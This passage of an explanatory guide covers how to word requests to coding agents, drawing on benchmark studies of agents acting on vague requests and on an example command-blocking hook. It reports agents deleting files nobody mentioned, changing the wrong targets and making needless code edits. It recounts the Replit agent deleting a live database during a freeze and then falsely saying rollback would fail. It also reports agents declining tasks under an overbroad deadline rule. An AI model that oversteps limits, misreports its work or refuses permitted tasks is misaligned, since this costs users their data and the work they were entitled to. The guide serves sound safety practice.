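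| "move those files" and "without overwriting anything" | Deleting a file for good, or replacing one with the same name |
| "Stop there" | Going on to tidy the tests, branches or packages |
| "tell me instead of working around it" | Changing access rights or looking for another login after an error |

The date in the filename is safer to use than the date on disk, which can change when somebody copies or restores a folder. Nobody can approve the list during an overnight run, so the developer could ask the agent to save it to a file and stop.

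These phrases help only if the agent follows them. `rm dev.db` would still work.

### Vague requests for servers and deployments

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how much such details matter. They wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents, security flaws or the behaviour of real tools. The tasks are routine jobs in running software, such as deleting stale branches, dropping an old stash, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

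Each task has 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording changes in three ways:

- **The action** has four levels of clarity, from a full description to a vague hint.
- **The target** also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates.
- **The possible damage** has two levels, depending on whether the request concerns a contained system or a shared or live one.

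The agents worked in containers without asking for approval. Git and ordinary file commands were real, while heavier services were simulated. Fixed rules compared the state before and after each run. A run was a safe success only if the agent took the intended action on the intended target and did nothing more. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.

The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the last column. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

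| Agent and model | Acted | Asked a question | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 1.7 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 44.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 |
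| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 31.8 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 |

In every configuration, the agents overstepped in more than half of the runs where they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

A vague target did the most harm. The next table covers only runs where the agent acted, and pools all five configurations:

| What varied in the request | Safe success, clearest or least dangerous wording | Safe success, vaguest or most dangerous wording | Wrong target, clearest or least dangerous | Wrong target, vaguest or most dangerous |
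|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 67.9% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| The action | 50.9% | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| The possible damage | 42.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |

An agent can often work out what "get rid of it" means when a request names one branch. But if several branches fit the description, the agent can't tell which one the user meant, however well it knows git. Naming the folder and the files is therefore probably the most useful part of the rewritten clean-up request.

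Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Adding "careful, this is production" to a vague request probably helps much less than naming the database.

Even when the request uniquely named its target, agents went too far in about a third of the runs where they acted. Some of those requests were vague about the action, but the type of system also mattered. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for other types. Changing an alert or routing rule for one service can affect other services that share it, even when the request clearly names only one.

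As with the other benchmarks, these percentages don't predict how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Ji and colleagues also accepted only one correct action for each task, and tested several small models that newer ones have since replaced. The comparisons between wordings are more useful because everything else in the task stayed fixed.

The benefit of clearer wording may also vary a lot between sets of tasks. Adding a paragraph about consent helped in the paired test by Qu and colleagues, but part of that result varied with the random seed. Without the paragraph, Claude Code running MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs with one seed and 6.6% with another.

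### Telling the agent that it may change nothing

A precise request can still be mistaken, as when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a colleague fixed yesterday. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* by giving agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fixes to the code. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, though the agent could add tests or comments.

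Five models in four harnesses still changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases when the request was mistaken. Such edits are usually easy to undo in a committed project, but they show how readily agents act on a user's mistake.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions. The table shows how often each model made needless changes:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini in Codex |
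|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address this | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug. If it isn't there, report that and change nothing. Otherwise, fix it | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the agent to check first wasn't enough. Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug as already fixed about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but it made far fewer needless changes when explicitly permitted to do nothing. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

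Git history also helped. Sonnet 4.6 had checked the history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, and in 31.4% of the other runs. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed both the `.git` folder and the ready-made test setup, the model's rate of needless changes rose from 35% to 50%. A commit with a clear message can therefore show the agent what is already done, as well as preserve the developer's work.

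The permission to do nothing also led models to skip necessary changes more often. In 150 other tasks, a weaker model had left a fix that didn't work, so the code still needed changing. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change in 70.7% of these tasks with the bare report and 81.3% with the permission. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77.3% and 93.6%. A developer who uses this wording should check any claim that nothing needed fixing.

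### Giving the agent a chance to ask

An agent can ask which files to delete instead of guessing. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the possible damage was greater. The researchers suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user makes agents more likely to ask, which would explain why Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode.

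The model asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode but overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of all runs compared with 32.2%. In OpenCode, it more often ended with a plan or a dry run where it might have asked, so the extra questions in Codex seem to have replaced harmless endings as much as dangerous ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested what happens when someone answers a coding agent's questions. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help, like one that a developer briefs in the evening and leaves running overnight.

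The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test:

| Model | No questions | Questions before starting | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Answering the agent's questions helped enormously, but giving it a full description helped more. Even with a full description, the models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so missing information wasn't the only problem. Li and colleagues measured whether the software worked, not whether the agent damaged anything. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer should answer an agent's questions before an overnight run and also write down details the agent might not think to ask about.

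Agents also need a way to stop when they get stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles in the way of repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent found enough evidence that it needed help, yet about a third of these runs continued until the budget ran out. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence. Adding a tool for handing the problem back to a person reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The instruction to "tell me instead of working around it" has the same aim, but Chen and colleagues tested a tool, and a sentence in a prompt may work less well.

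### Agents that break clear instructions

Direct requests don't always keep an agent within its task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes about 7,400 short coding tasks, such as deleting the file at a given path or moving a named function to another file. In 8% to 24% of runs on the file tasks, depending on the agent and model, the open-source agents OpenHands and smolagents deleted files that the request didn't mention. GPT-5 in smolagents had the highest rate.

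Some of these mistakes were still guesses, because one of the four kinds of file task required the agent to find a file that didn't belong in a folder. Do and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better prompting can't solve the problem and that agents need better tools. Their remedy reduced misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, but it combined new tools with written guidelines, so these figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

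A better-known failure happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune, the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

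When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when database queries came back empty. Like the agent's confession at PocketOS, this is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

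Lemkin asked on X how anybody could use such a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He announced three changes:

- Replit began separating development and production databases automatically.
- It improved its rollback system.
- It started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code.

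Separating the databases matters most, because the freeze evidently was not technically enforced and the agent could still access the live data. Clearer wording could hardly have helped, because the agent already had an instruction to wait for approval.

### Standing rules and command-blocking hooks

Developers can avoid repeating the same warnings in every prompt by putting them in a file in the repository, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The harness gives the model the file's text at the start of a session. A rule for the bookings project might be "Never run `git clean`. `dev.db` isn't in git."

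Few developers seem to use agent instruction files mainly for safety. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 2,303 such files, which found that most edits were small and concerned how the software should work. Other kinds of requirements were rare.

The maker of an agent also writes built-in instructions, such as OpenAI's new instruction to Codex not to reuse `$HOME`, which the harness sends with every request. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) describes built-in instructions as one of five safety layers in OpenDev, an open-source agent. They cover, for example, reading a file before editing it and using git safely. Bui also warns that instructions from the start of a long session lose influence over time, so OpenDev repeats the relevant ones when the agent is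 about to make a decision. This loss of influence may matter in an overnight run, when the developer's rules could be hundreds of tool calls back.

Rules in a file and built-in instructions are both text for the model to follow. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a command. It can block the command whatever the model has decided. In OpenDev, the hook receives the details of the proposed command and blocks it by finishing with exit code 2. A simple hook might look like this:

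```
#!/bin/sh
if grep -Eq 'git (reset --hard|clean)|rm -[a-z]*r'; then
  echo "Blocked. Ask the developer first." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

This hook would stop `git clean -fdx` even if the agent had forgotten the rule about `dev.db`. But it only matches certain text, so it would allow `rm dev.db` or a deletion inside a script. A sandbox doesn't depend on how the agent writes a command. The agent must also be prevented from editing the hook's script or disabling the hook in the settings.

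### One developer's rules over six weeks

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) compares written rules and automatic checks in a personal repository that three agent tools edited every day. The repository held notes and small scripts for a job search, language study and paperwork. Over about six weeks, the developer recorded 118 failures. The largest group, 48, involved outdated documentation, and only six were destructive or risky actions.

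The repository had a hook that checked shell commands by matching their text. In 74 recorded Claude Code sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to force-push. It missed `git -C <path> reset --hard` because the extra option separated `git` from `reset`. It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures in throwaway clones, three times with the fix and three times without it. The results that bear on wording were mixed:

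- **A written rule about time estimates made no difference.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated at least twice the real running time in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.
- **A written ban on em-dashes in cover letters sometimes failed.** Two older Claude models broke it in two of 12 drafts. An automatic check rejected one of these before the commit, and the agent corrected it. The other was committed in a run without the check.
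- **A written rule about deadlines worked too well.** It told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The old clones contained past deadlines that looked imminent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in seven of 30 runs.

The replay of a destructive `git reset --hard` provides little evidence about the hook because Sonnet 5.5 never tried the command in six runs, with or without the hook. It saved the uncommitted changes to a separate file each time.

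One user's results can't show how well such rules work in general. The same person designed the repository, wrote most of the fixes, chose which failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. The clearest result came from a check for outdated counts in the documentation. The failure occurred in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it, a split that chance would produce about one time in ten. None of the replays measured whether a written rule prevents lost work.

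The method is still useful to other developers, because all 30 Sonnet 5.5 runs together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Developers who rely on a rule such as "never run `git clean`" could test it on a disposable clone, using a task that gives the agent a reason to break it. One failure would show that the rule needs a hook or a sandbox as a backup, though a few successful runs wouldn't prove that it always works.

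Precise wording makes the agent less likely to guess wrong, but it can't enforce a limit. For the bookings clean-up, the developer should name the exports and still copy `dev.db` elsewhere first, in case the agent deletes it.
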